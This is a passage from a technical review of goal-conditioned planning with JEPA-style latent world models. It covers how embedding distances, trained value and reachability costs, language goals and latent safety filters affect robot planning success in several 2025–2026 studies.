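The decoded-position cost is also the easiest of the three to inspect, because it compares two pairs of coordinates in known units. But someone has to choose position as the relevant quantity and know the true positions to fit the probe. For a cup on a cluttered table, the list of relevant quantities would be longer and harder to complete.

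The study is an independent preprint that builds on Singh's own reproduction. It covers one simple environment, with one training run for each set of weights. The distance flattens with the original weights too, so a mistake in Singh's training is an unlikely cause, but the results do not show how common the problem is elsewhere.

### Close in space, far in steps

The learned cost followed spatial distance less accurately than the decoded positions did, with a correlation of 0.819 against 0.990, but still gave better planning results on Singh's main version. He traced this to the wall. For pairs of positions the same distance apart, the learned cost was 24% higher on average when the wall lay between them. The squared latent distance was 4% lower, and the distance between decoded positions is unaffected by the wall by construction. Planning depends on how many steps remain, and two points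 on either side of a wall can be close in space but many steps apart.

Even a perfect measure of spatial distance is therefore a flawed objective. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* provides the clearest evidence. It replaced the world model with the simulator itself, so that every prediction was exact, and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and the objects from their targets. The planner looked five steps ahead, and its success rate still fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets twenty steps away. As in the line example, some tasks require a detour that first increases the distance. Planning improved when the target lay within the steps the planner imagined, but switching between Euclidean and cosine distance did not extend the planner's range.

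Any squared distance also has the same value in both directions, even though a gripper can easily tip over a cup that it cannot set upright again. According to *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026), the usual methods of preventing collapse also mix tipped and upright cups together in the embedding space, so the planner cannot avoid irreversible events. The paper proposes a learned distance from one state to another that can differ from the distance back. Singh's learned cost would not help because he made it symmetric. Symmetry is harmless in Two-Room, where the agent can always walk back, but a robot that should avoid breaking things needs a cost that can differ between the two directions.

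### Information that barely affects the distance

The same gap between information and distance appears outside Two-Room, which is a very simple world. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) tested LeWorldModel and DINO-WM on five tasks, measuring the rank correlation between latent distance and distance in the variables that define the task, such as an object's position and orientation. For LeWorldModel, the correlation was 0.13 on Push-T, 0.18 on Reacher (a simulated arm) and 0.00 on Cube (an arm that moves a cube). Trained probes nevertheless recovered most of these variables accurately from both models.

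Their explanation is based on how much the embeddings vary along each direction. If the variance along direction $j$ is $\lambda_j$, that direction contributes $2\lambda_j$ on average to the squared distance between two random embeddings. A probe can scale up a low-variance direction by any factor, but the planner's cost uses the distance without rescaling.

If an embedding has 192 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1, and two of them give an object's position exactly, a probe can recover the position perfectly. But the other 190 numbers contribute most of the distance, so the correlation between latent distance and object distance is only √(2/192) ≈ 0.10. If the two position numbers have a variance of 0.01 instead, the probe can still recover the position perfectly by multiplying them by 10, but the correlation falls to about 0.001. The penalty in LeWorldModel is designed to produce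 the first case, so weak correlations are expected when a task depends on few variables.

Hu and colleagues propose a remedy called SCALE, which adds a training loss computed on pairs of frames. The loss falls as latent distances correlate more strongly with distances in the task variables. SCALE needs the simulator's true state only during training and leaves the planner and its cost formula unchanged. The table gives success rates using a variant of CEM, averaged over five levels of computing effort.

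| Task | Correlation, LeWorldModel | Correlation, DINO-WM | Success, LeWorldModel | Success, with SCALE | Success, DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.70 | 63.9% | 68.3% | 51.7% |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.46 | 78.8% | 81.4% | 73.3% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 | 64.3% | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.85 | 82.5% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 | 80.9% | 83.4% | 90.4% |

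SCALE improved LeWorldModel on every task, but mostly by a few percentage points, far less than Singh's repairs did. The largest gain was again in Two-Room. A better latent distance also did not guarantee a higher success rate. On Push-T, Reacher and Cube, DINO-WM's latent distance followed the task much more closely than LeWorldModel's, but DINO-WM succeeded less often.

Prediction error is part of the reason. Relative to the spread of each model's embeddings, DINO-WM's error for the end of a plan was about eight times as large as LeWorldModel's on Push-T and about three times as large on Reacher. Hu and colleagues prove that the plan with the lowest cost can be worse than the best available candidate by at most the sum of two terms. The first is zero when the latent distance correlates perfectly with the task distance, and the second is zero when the predictions are exact. On Cube, however,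 DINO-WM and LeWorldModel had similar prediction errors, so the second term does not obviously account for DINO-WM's lower success there.

A control model instead learned to predict the same task variables from the embedding, which made them easy to decode without giving them more weight in the distance. It planned worse than SCALE on four tasks and marginally better on Push-T (69.1%). This supports the distinction between information an embedding stores and information a planner can use, though the differences are small and come from two training runs per model.

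SCALE requires someone to choose the task variables. Hu and colleagues describe their choice, a short list of positions and similar quantities without velocities, as a simple human judgement. The list is much easier to read than 192 unlabelled numbers, and an inspector could easily see that it omitted, say, the force on the cup. But the planner still minimises a distance between embeddings, which reflects the listed variables only to the extent that training succeeded.

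### When the encoder drops the objects

In the studies described so far, the embedding contained the information but the distance did not make full use of it. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the encoder lost the information altogether. They built SLIM, a set of pushing tasks with several small objects and two coloured zones. LeWorldModel, which had succeeded in 98% of trials on Push-T, succeeded in 3 of 1,200 on SLIM after being trained on it.

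Random actions change 0.64% of the image per prediction step on Push-T and 0.37% on SLIM, although the two environments look similar. The block in Push-T is large and moves whenever the agent touches it, whereas the pusher in SLIM rarely hits anything. An encoder that ignores the pusher and the objects therefore adds little to the training error. The penalty against collapse does not prevent this, because it requires the embeddings to vary but does not specify what they must vary with.

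A probe trained to locate the pusher from the embedding was off by 163 pixels on average, about the same as always guessing the average position. Over 1,000 random plans, the cost varied by about 0.1% of its mean, so the planner had almost no basis for choosing among them. Inspecting the goal image and the cost formula would not have revealed this problem.

Strohm and colleagues addressed the problem by adding a training task in which a small network infers the action from two consecutive embeddings. This forces the encoder to keep whatever the action changes, and the network is discarded after training. The probe's error then fell to 8.5 pixels and average success rose to 35%. When they shuffled the actions, success stayed at 0.2%, so the gain came from the information about actions. A frozen DINOv2 encoder without the extra task reached only 5%, which suggests that a strong pretrained encoder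 does not prevent the problem in such scenes.

Success averaged 35% but varied widely by task. The repaired model solved 99% of tasks that only required moving the pusher to a zone, 24% of straight pushes, 16% of pushes that needed steering, and none of the hardest. Its result on straight pushes is only slightly better than the 20% solved by a policy that ignores the goal and always moves in one well-chosen direction. As in the robot trials, pictures of intermediate stages helped greatly, raising one repaired model's success from 27% to 62% on straight pushes and from 16% to 55% on steered ones.

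The researchers also changed the physics to test their explanation. Doubling the size of the objects barely changed the fraction of the image that changes, and the unrepaired model failed all 400 trials. Lighter objects and a larger, faster pusher raised that fraction to 1.65%, and the same model then succeeded in 53% of trials. In the cup example, an encoder trained on recordings in which the robot rarely touches the cup could omit the cup.

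Strohm and colleagues propose a check for this failure that needs no robot or simulator. A tester gives the predictor 32 random actions from the same state, then divides how much the predicted embeddings differ from one another by how far they move from the starting point. Of the 28 configurations they trained, every one with a ratio below about 0.05 failed to plan. Above that value, success ranged from 1% to 83%. Passing the check therefore rules out an encoder that ignores actions, but does not show that the planner will reach its goals.

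## Experiments that train the cost

In the simulation studies, planners often failed because the distance between two embeddings poorly predicted how much work remained. Several groups have kept the goal image and the search but trained the cost, or the space in which the planner measures it, on an additional signal. The learned number of steps in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* and the SCALE loss of Hu and colleagues are two examples. The signal becomes part of the agent's objective, so an auditor has to examine it along with the goal image.

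### The reaching cost and its value function

In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026), Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, start from what they call a reaching cost. The cost is 1 for every step on which the agent is not at the goal and 0 once it is there.

A goal-conditioned value function $V^*(s, g)$ is the best total an agent can achieve from state $s$ when its goal is $g$, with costs counted as negative. If the goal is $n$ steps away, the total is $-n$. Destrade and colleagues shrink each later step by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that

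$$-V^*(s,g) = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.98$, this is 9.1 for a goal 10 steps away and 43.4 for a goal 100 steps away. They train the encoder $E$ so that the distance between two embeddings approximates this number:

$$V(s,g) = -\|E(s) - E(g)\|_2.$$

The planner still minimises an embedding distance, but the distance now stands for the steps that remain.

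Nobody has to count those steps. For each recorded move from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, training compares the current estimate with the estimate one step later:

$$\delta = -1 + \gamma V(s_{t+1}, g) - V(s_t, g).$$

If the estimated distance to the goal is 10 before the move and 8 after it, then δ = −1 − 7.84 + 10 = 1.16. The move turned out better than estimated, so training shortens the estimated distance from $s_t$. The loss is $\delta^2$ with a weight of 0.8 when $\delta$ is positive and 0.2 when it is negative, so positive errors count four times as much as negative ones of the same size. The weights differ because the recordings show random movement. With equal weights, the estimate would reflect how long a randomly moving agent takes to reach the goal, but planning requires an estimate of how long a good route takes.

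### Why an ordinary distance fails at a one-way door

An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, but the number of steps between two places may not be. Suppose a door lets the agent pass only from room A to room B, and the goal is just inside room A, two steps from the far side of the door. Once in room B, the agent can return only by a two-way corridor 20 steps long.

A symmetric distance gives the same number for both directions. If training weights the directions equally, the number that minimizes squared error is the average of their two targets.

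| Agent's position | Steps to the goal | Steps from the goal | Best symmetric distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the door in room B | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| 5 steps along the corridor | 15 | 7 | 11 |
| 9 steps along the corridor | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 15 steps along the corridor | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The cost stays at 11 for the first nine steps of the only route home, so a planner that looks five steps ahead finds no reduction in cost from starting along it. If the recordings contain more trips through the door than round the corridor, the fitted distance at the door falls towards 2, and waiting at a door that will not open becomes the plan with the lowest cost. More training cannot remove this error, because a symmetric function cannot return 20 in one direction and 2 in the other for the same pair of states.

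A quasi-distance can represent step counts that differ by direction. Like an ordinary distance, it is never negative, is zero from a state to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$, but $d(x,y)$ may differ from $d(y,x)$. Minimum step counts have these properties. They obey the triangle inequality because a route through a third state cannot be shorter than the best route. In the door example, a quasi-distance can be 20 from the door to the goal and 2 in the other direction, and the cost then falls by 1 with every step along the corridor.

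### What value shaping achieved

Destrade and colleagues tested both kinds of distance in two simulated environments. In the wall environment, the agent has to pass through a door to reach a goal on the other side. They made two datasets for it, one with small steps and one with larger steps. In the maze, the agent has inertia and the layouts do not appear in training. The table shows success rates from 200 wall trials and 80 maze trials per model. The baseline learns by prediction, with a penalty against collapse.

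| Training of the encoder | Wall, small steps | Wall, larger steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction (baseline) | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Value loss, ordinary distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Value loss, quasi-distance | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Value loss and prediction together, quasi-distance | 61% | 85% | 43% |

The quasi-distance clearly helped in the wall environment. In the maze, it succeeded in about seven more trials than the baseline, which could be chance. The doors open both ways, so the true step counts are symmetric and these trials do not test the main theoretical advantage of a quasi-distance. It still beat the ordinary distance, which the researchers attribute to a more expressive network.

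The best models came from training the encoder on the value loss alone and adding the predictor afterwards. This loss favors information that helps the agent reach goals and puts little pressure on the encoder to keep anything else. If heat never affects how long a route takes, the embedding may omit it, and a guardrail cost computed from that embedding could not penalize heat.

Destrade and colleagues also tried separate encoders for predictions and for the cost, which would let engineers replace the cost without changing the world model. On the wall task with small steps, the two-encoder version reached 60%, compared with 63% for a single encoder using the same ordinary distance.

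The learned values are least reliable far from the goal, because distant combinations of state and goal are rare in the training data and discounting makes the differences between their values tiny. For the quasi-distance, the researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.93, so the 51st step adds only 0.027 to the target. The cost therefore flattens at long range by construction. Singh found that the cost in LeWorldModel also flattens at long range, though unintentionally. The researchers also warn that their loss is biased in random environments. It favours good surprises, so it treats a lucky outcome as one the agent can bring about at will, which is dangerous if the unlucky outcome breaks something.

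The specification here is the reaching cost, which an auditor can read in full. It depends only on whether and how soon the agent reaches the goal, so a careful route and a destructive one of the same length have the same cost. Whether the trained distance matches the reaching cost is a separate question, and checking it requires a simulator in which someone can count the steps.

### Learning from the order of events

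The reaching cost treats every step alike. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, use a looser signal, the order in which an agent encountered things on its way to a goal. They freeze the encoder and the world model and train a small adapter network that transforms embeddings just before the planner measures their distance. The adapter initially leaves embeddings unchanged, so the first plans are the same as without it.

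On a successful run, a later image should usually have a lower cost than an earlier one. For an earlier image $e$, a later image $l$ and a goal $g$, the loss is

$$\max\{0,\; m + c(l,g) - c(e,g)\},$$

where $c$ is the adapted distance and $m$ a fixed margin. With a margin of 1 and costs of 5 for the earlier image and 4.5 for the later one, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the later image costs 4 or less.

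The raw distance is usually a good guide near the goal, and the curriculum extends this outwards.

1. The planner starts from positions in a small square around each training goal and records its runs.
2. The researchers cut out loops and train the adapter on pairs of images from the successful runs. They also use failed runs, ranking images by how close they come to successful routes according to the current adapter.
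3. After three rounds, they enlarge the square and repeat the process with the updated cost.

The experiments tested the method in DotWall, which has two rooms and a doorway, and in a U-shaped maze. The test goals were new to the adapter.

| Test cases | Raw distance | Adapted distance |
|---|---|---|
| DotWall, all | 27 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| DotWall, goal in the other room | 6 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Maze, all | 41 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
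| Maze, goal behind the central wall | 16 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then moved the wall and the doorway and tested the cost directly. They rendered the ball at 688 permitted positions and compared the cost of each image with the length of the shortest route. The adapted cost ranked pairs of positions in the same order as route length in 85.8% of cases, up from 71.9%. Near the doorway, 15.6% of the steps that shortened the route still raised the cost, down from 39.2%. They did not run the planner in the altered rooms.

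This audit of the cost is about as thorough as possible, but it depends on the world having only two coordinates. A table with several objects has far too many arrangements to render them all. The researchers mention that this growth in the number of possible states also limits their training method, which needs starting positions that cover the space.

A trained cost gets its specification from a success signal and the planner's own experience. If the gripper knocks a spoon off the table on a successful trip to the cup, the training pairs rank images after the fall above those before it. Someone could find this by looking through the pairs, but not by looking at the adapter's weights. An early version of the cost also influences which runs become training data for the next, so its errors can reinforce themselves.

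Other groups train the cost on existing recordings. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) also adds a trained cost to a frozen model. A planner limited to 50 actions succeeded in 1.7% of trials with the raw squared distance and 97.5% with the trained cost. When the researchers shuffled the time labels as a control, the same network succeeded in none of its trials with distant goals, so the gain came from the order of events and not from the additional network.

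*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) describes a network that predicts whether one state can be reached from another within a given number of steps. The order of the two states matters, so the network can represent a door that opens from only one side. It trains on predicted embeddings as well as embeddings of real images, which addresses the mismatch between the two that spoiled one of Singh's learned costs. But its labels come from the number of steps between two frames of a recording, so neighbouring states can be labelled as far apart when the recorded path meanders.

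*Progress-JEPA* (2026) reports that planning with a learned measure of elapsed time helps on tasks where the layout of the space determines progress. On tasks with a lot of contact, it reports better results from training the embeddings on elapsed time and then planning with the plain distance between them.

### The success criterion as a training target

Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, take their supervision signal from the rule that decides whether a trial succeeds. In their cube-stacking task, the robot's hand must end within 2 cm of its goal position and the cube within 4 cm of its own. A linear readout of LeWorldModel's embedding located the hand with a median error of 3.2 cm, so the embedding did not reliably distinguish a success from a near miss.

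They add a linear layer $W_k$ for each quantity $k$ in the criterion and train the model with

$$L = L_{\text{wm}} + \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{d_k}\left(\overline{\|W_k z_t - p_t^{(k)}\|^2} + \overline{\|W_k \hat z_t - p_t^{(k)}\|^2}\right).$$

Here $L_{\text{wm}}$ is the original training loss, $z_t$ is the encoder's embedding, $\hat z_t$ is the predicted embedding, and $p_t^{(k)}$ is the true value of the quantity, which has $d_k$ dimensions. The bars mark averages over time, and $\lambda_k$ is a weight. The researchers discard the linear layers after training, so the planner uses the same distance formula as before.

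The table shows success rates over 2,000 matched trials per model. The training targets include every quantity in the criterion, which for Cube is only the block's position.

| Task | LeWorldModel | With the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 91.5% | 95.0% |
| Cube | 68.5% | 71.9% |
| Stacking cubes | 30.1% | 35.2% |
| Inserting a coffee pod | 34.0% | 33.4% |

The gains are modest, and each comes from a single training run. On the stacking task, five models with different weights and random starting points gained between 1.35 and 11.35 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

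Training on an incomplete list of targets lowered success in some trials, even though the overall success rate hardly changed. Hara and Suzuki separated stacking trials in which the cube was already in place, and only the hand's position mattered, from those in which the robot had to move the cube. Training on the hand's position alone raised success by 5.9 points when the cube was already in place and lowered it by 8.2 points when the robot had to move it. Training on the objects alone lowered success by 7.9 points in the first group and raised it by 6.8 points in the second. The overall rates fell by only 1.3 points with hand-only training and 0.4 points with object-only training.

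A more readable embedding does not guarantee better plans. With a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, the added loss halved the error in locating the hand, from 1.18 to 0.58 cm, but success on the stacking task fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. Two changes to the distance formula did not fix the drop, and the researchers do not know its cause.

Of the signals in these experiments, a success criterion is the easiest for an outsider to criticise, and Hara and Suzuki's own checks show why such criticism is useful. The Push-T criterion combines the errors of the pusher and the block into one distance with a limit of 20 units. In the median trial, the pusher accounted for 86% of the squared distance, so the criterion mostly measures where the pusher ends up, although the task is to push the block. In the coffee task, the condition on the pod alone accepted 24.6% of states from unrelated recordings, presumably because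 the pod always ends up inside the machine. Adding the condition on the hand reduced this to 4.7%. An auditor could test any criterion by counting how many unrelated states it accepts.

The researchers argue that the criterion, not the designer, determines what the model must retain. But they wrote the criteria for the stacking and coffee tasks themselves, including the tolerances, so the designer still makes that choice, only at an earlier stage. The criteria also cover only positions and angles, and a trial succeeds if they are met at any single step, so a robot that spills the coffee and then reaches the right pose would pass.

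### Physical states and actions as labels

A designer can also skip the criterion and supervise everything the simulator records. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues add two training tasks to a small JEPA model. One is inverse dynamics, the task of inferring actions that also helped Strohm and colleagues. The other is state alignment, which infers the measured physical state $s_t$ from two embeddings, since a single still image does not reveal velocity:

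$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,\|G(z_{t-1}, z_t) - s_t\|^2 + \beta\,\|H(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t\|^2.$$

$G$ and $H$ are small networks that the planner does not use, and both weights are 1. The success rates below average three training runs, each tested on the same 50 problems. The LeWorldModel figures come from that model's own paper.

| Task | Inverse dynamics alone | With state alignment | LeWorldModel |
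|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 94% | 100% | 87% |
| Reacher | 63% | 85% | 86% |
| Push-T | 83% | 98% | 96% |
| Cube | 85% | 87% | 74% |

State alignment made a large difference on Reacher and Push-T. On Cube, the difference was only two percentage points, or three trials in 150. All goals were 25 steps ahead, so the results do not show whether physical labels would fix the failures that Singh found with distant goals.

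The state labels specify what the embedding has to preserve, while the goal image specifies which outcome is good. As with SCALE, an auditor can check the list of labeled quantities for gaps but cannot tell from it how much each one counts in the distance. Outside a simulator, no complete list of physical quantities exists, so engineers would have to choose which ones to measure.

Liu and colleagues also give a reason not to use the straightness of embedding paths as a substitute for planning tests. Some researchers train embeddings so that recorded movements form straighter paths, because straight-line distance then matches the distance travelled. On Cube, LeWorldModel planned worse than the state-aligned model even though its paths were straighter (0.69 against 0.55, with a maximum of 1).

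### A curved distance

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoWorld*, change the geometry and add no new labels. They map V-JEPA 2's embeddings into a ball and measure hyperbolic distance, in which the same gap counts for more near the edge:

$$d(u,v) = \frac{1}{\sqrt c}\,\operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(1 + \frac{2c\,\|u-v\|^2}{(1-c\|u\|^2)(1-c\|v\|^2)}\right).$$

With the curvature $c$ set to 1, the points 0 and 0.5 on a line through the centre are 1.10 apart, while 0.4 and 0.9 are 2.10 apart. Hyperbolic space suits branching structures, and the researchers expect possible futures to branch like a tree. But the distance is symmetric in $u$ and $v$, so it would fail at the one-way door, as any symmetric distance would.

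A second stage, called geometric reinforcement learning, uses the negative distance between predicted and actual states as its reward. In effect, it trains the predictor to be accurate over several steps, with no information about which outcomes people prefer. This stage also penalises predicted paths that violate the triangle inequality. Hyperbolic distance always satisfies that inequality, as the paper states, so the penalty as written is always zero.

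Zhang and colleagues tested GeoWorld on instructional videos. The model is given a clip of the start and a clip of the result and has to name the steps in between. It succeeds only if its sequence matches the video exactly. The table compares the largest models.

| Videos and number of steps | V-JEPA 2 | GeoWorld |
|---|---|---|
| CrossTask, 3 steps | 50.2% | 51.7% |
| CrossTask, 4 steps | 35.0% | 37.0% |
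| COIN, 3 steps | 42.7% | 45.3% |
| COIN, 4 steps | 31.6% | 33.3% |

The gains are small but consistent. They do not show that hyperbolic energy would help a robot, since matching a video's labels carries no risk of collision or a missed grasp. The cost's specification comes from what the people in the videos happened to do and from the assumption about branching. An auditor can read the curvature, but it does not show which states are close to each other. The supplement to *GeoWorld* reports that the curvature fell from 1 to about 0.3 during training, so the model settled on a flatter space.

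### Differences from the 2022 critic

LeCun's critic predicts a hard-wired intrinsic cost, so an auditor can check each estimate against the intrinsic cost that follows as the agent continues. Value-shaped embeddings come closest to this arrangement because the reaching cost is fixed and readable, and the trained distance predicts its discounted sum, one of the targets that LeCun mentions for the critic.

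The main difference is that LeCun's critic is a separate module that takes the state as input, whereas Destrade and colleagues build the value into the encoder. Adding a term to LeCun's intrinsic cost would mean retraining the critic. Changing the reaching cost used by Destrade and colleagues would mean retraining the encoder and then the predictor, which learned to predict the old embeddings. An auditor would then have to test the whole world model again.

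The reaching cost could also include penalties for hazards on the way to the goal. Suppose each step costs 1, plus 5 if the gripper is beside the hot pan. A direct route of four steps, one of them beside the pan, costs 9, while a detour of seven steps costs 7. A quasi-distance trained on this cost would steer the planner around the pan even if the pan lay beyond its planning horizon. This would combine a hard-wired cost with a goal image, though it would need recordings that include heat. None of these studies tests this.

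When a cost is learned from the order of events, no formula gives the correct cost of a given state. Researchers can still check whether the cost falls along a recorded route and whether the planner reaches the goal.

Neither Hara and Suzuki nor Liu and colleagues train a cost function, so their planners stay as hard to interpret as any that use a goal-image energy. But both groups' training produces something useful to an auditor, which they remove before planning. In the stacking task, Hara and Suzuki train linear layers, with only 1,737 parameters, that convert an embedding into positions in centimetres. Keeping these layers would let an auditor read where a plan is expected to leave the hand and the cubes, and compare that with where they end up.

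## Tests of language goals and safety limits

A trained cost changes how a planner measures distance to a goal image, but the operator still has to express the whole task in that image. Researchers have tried letting the operator state the goal in words and adding separate limits on the states an agent may enter.

### What a goal image fixes and what it omits

Suppose the operator wants the cup on a shelf and photographs it there in the morning. The photograph also shows the arm folded back and a bowl on the table. Many other scenes would satisfy her equally well, but the energy is zero only for the embedding of this one. A change in the light by evening matters little because it affects every plan about equally. The arm's pose matters more, because the planner can lower the energy by folding the arm back even if the cup has not moved. If someone has since put the bowl in the sink, returning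 it to the table also lowers the energy.

A goal photograph omits the route, the gripper's force, the order of the steps and the states the robot must avoid. A good enough predictor could work out the order from how objects behave, but people often supply it, as with V-JEPA 2-AC's subgoal photographs. The block-stacking planner in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* minimises the distance to a goal arrangement. Its best version also has hand-written rules, such as that a block can move only if nothing rests on it, and according to the ablations, much of that version's advantage comes from knowing which actions are possible.

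No predictor can recover the force limits or the forbidden states, because these depend on what people want. For example, a photograph of a cup on a shelf does not show whether the robot arm may swing over an open laptop on the way there.

### From a sentence to a target embedding

The instruction "Put the cup on the shelf" rightly leaves the light, the bowl and the arm unspecified. But a planner needs some translation to measure the distance between a predicted embedding and a sentence. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes LAGO, a system that trains one predictor to make two kinds of prediction. Given an action, it estimates the next embedding. Given an instruction and a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1, it estimates the embedding of the scene once that fraction of the remaining task is complete.

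For the second job, they used 10,000 expert demonstrations with written instructions. Training picks a frame $j$ and a later frame $k$ from a demonstration of $G$ frames, sets

$$\rho = \frac{k-j}{G-1-j},$$

and reduces the squared error between the predicted embedding and the embedding of frame $k$. In a demonstration of 21 frames, frame 10 is halfway from frame 0, so $\rho = 10/20 = 0.5$.

During planning, the predictor outputs five targets, at $\rho$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. CEM then searches for actions whose predicted path passes close to each target at some point. The predictor computes new targets every time the agent replans.

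LAGO reached every goal in Two-Room, including at distances where LeWorldModel, planning towards a goal image, reached none. In Kingdom, a grid world where stepping into water is fatal, LAGO reached 84% of goals ten steps away, compared with 30% for a policy that copied the same demonstrations. The copying policy was better at moving a cube with a simulated arm over the two longest distances (45% to 29%, and 40% to 11%).

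LAGO's cost has no term for water, so an auditor who read only the cost formula would not find a rule about avoiding it. The plans presumably avoid water because the expert's demonstrated routes did, so the predicted targets lead around it. When the researchers changed a setting so that the cost pulled every step towards every target, which favours straight lines, success in Kingdom fell from 80% to 0%.

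To measure how much the translation reduces performance, Barbeau and colleagues replaced the predicted targets with points on the true shortest path. This made no difference in Two-Room or on the cube task. In Kingdom it helped increasingly from ten steps onwards, so wrong targets became the main cause of failure at long range. The planner cannot detect a wrong target, because a plan that reaches it has a low cost. People can easily read the instruction, but the planner minimises distances to unlabelled embeddings that change with every plan. The inferred subgoals in LeCun's hierarchical design would also change with every plan.

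### Testing the translation

Strohm and colleagues tested the translation of sentences into goal embeddings in several ways that an auditor could copy. They kept their repaired world model fixed and trained a small network to produce a goal embedding from the current embedding and a sentence. On tasks that only required moving the pusher to a coloured zone, the planner succeeded in 84% of trials with sentences and 100% with goal images.

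They then swapped the two zones, so that a zone of the wrong colour lay where the target usually was. The pusher finished closer to the named zone in all 300 trials, so the network had not simply learned the usual position. When they replaced the sentence's embedding with zeros, one of 400 trials across all tasks succeeded.

When the goal was a single sentence, about 4% of object-pushing trials succeeded. Three sentences in sequence (get behind the object, push it halfway, finish at the zone) raised this to 25%, so the order of steps matters as much for language goals as for images. With nouns that were not in the network's training data, success fell to 9% on straight pushes and 6% on steered ones. An operator who uses a new name for the same object can therefore change the objective without knowing it.

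### Scoring plans against words

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded World Model*, avoid training a translation. They start from a frozen model that other researchers had trained to find videos from written descriptions, so it already places videos and text in one embedding space. Their predictor estimates how this model would encode the video that follows a candidate action. The cost of the plan is

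$$C = -\langle z_{\text{plan}}, z_{\text{text}} \rangle,$$

the negative cosine similarity between the predicted video's embedding and the instruction's embedding. Training the predictor requires only recordings of videos and actions, without any language.

The planner succeeded on 87% of 288 simulated tasks that used new images and wording. Ten models that turn images and instructions directly into actions, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, averaged 22%. In a more realistic simulator, the planner completed all 70 trials. V-JEPA 2-AC used a goal image to choose among the same 16 candidate movements and completed 25 trials. It failed the other 45 because it picked the wrong object or destination. On a real Franka arm, Li and colleagues' planner completed 55 of 60 picking or placing steps, and in two of the five failures it chose an object close to the right one.

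They also separated prediction errors from errors in the cost by giving the planner the true future of each candidate. The planner then solved 93% of the 288 tasks. It solved 33% with a smaller version of the same video-language model and 0% with a different kind of video encoder. Because the futures were exact, those failures came from the scoring. Barbeau and colleagues found the same weakness in Kingdom, where a general vision-language model scoring exact futures solved 6% of tasks. Running a language cost on real outcomes is a useful first test because it takes little effort, and a cost that fails there cannot be trusted on predictions.

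The sentence, like a goal photograph, does not specify force or forbidden states. On the real arm, a conventional motion planner proposed the 16 movements and had already ruled out collisions, so the language cost was only used to choose among them.

### A limit as a weight or as a constraint

When the goal does not include a limit, someone has to add it to the planner. The simplest way is to add a penalty to the cost, $C = d + w\,v$, where $d$ is the distance to the goal, $v$ measures how badly the plan breaks the limit, and $w$ is a weight.

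Suppose plan A takes the gripper over a hot pan and ends near the goal, while plan B avoids the pan and ends further away.

| Plan | Distance | Violation | Cost at weight 0.5 | Cost at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The planner picks A at a weight of 0.5 and B at a weight of 1. The choice changes at 0.8, but that threshold is specific to these two plans. If A's violation were 0.1, the weight would have to exceed 4 for the planner to pick B. If a new encoder doubled all distances, A would cost 0.9 and B 1.2 at a weight of 1, so the planner would pick A and go over the pan again, even though the weight had not changed.

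With a hard constraint, the planner discards every plan whose violation exceeds a limit, then compares the distances of the rest. With a limit of 0, it chooses B whatever the scale of the distances. But a learned measure of violation is rarely exactly 0, so someone has to choose a threshold. If every sampled plan breaks the limit, the planner needs a fallback, such as braking. And if the model mistakenly gives A a violation of 0, both methods choose A.

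Some safety constraints proposed for latent planners may act only as weighted penalties. *VJEPA* (2026) multiplies a probability distribution for the goal by one for the safety region, and describes this as confining the plan to states that satisfy both. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding energies, so forbidden states are ruled out only if the safety distribution gives them a probability of exactly zero. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses an explicitly weighted safety penalty as a baseline. The penalty is zero near recorded safe states and grows with the square of the distance beyond them.

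In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a simulated arm to lift a green block from between two red ones, with a penalty for toppling the red blocks. They tried a range of weights, and the best policy they found still toppled a red block in 36% of 50 trials.

### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura and colleagues then added a latent safety filter, a separate program that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces it if necessary. They built one for a real Franka arm that has to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling them.

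1. They recorded 1,300 runs, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 were lifts without a spill and 150 were lifts with one. On these they trained a world model of the DINO-WM type.
2. They labelled by hand the images in which a failure was visible.
3. A small network learned to turn an embedding $z$ into a number $\ell(z)$, which is positive for safe states and negative for failures.
4. A second network learned a safety value from futures that the world model predicted, so the robot did not have to spill any more sweets. Apart from a discount factor, the value is
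$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\},$$
where $z'$ is the predicted embedding after action $a$. A third network learned which action keeps this value highest.
5. Fifteen times a second, the filter predicts the result of the proposed action. If $V(z')$ is above 0.3, the robot carries the action out. Otherwise it carries out the safest action that the third network has learned.

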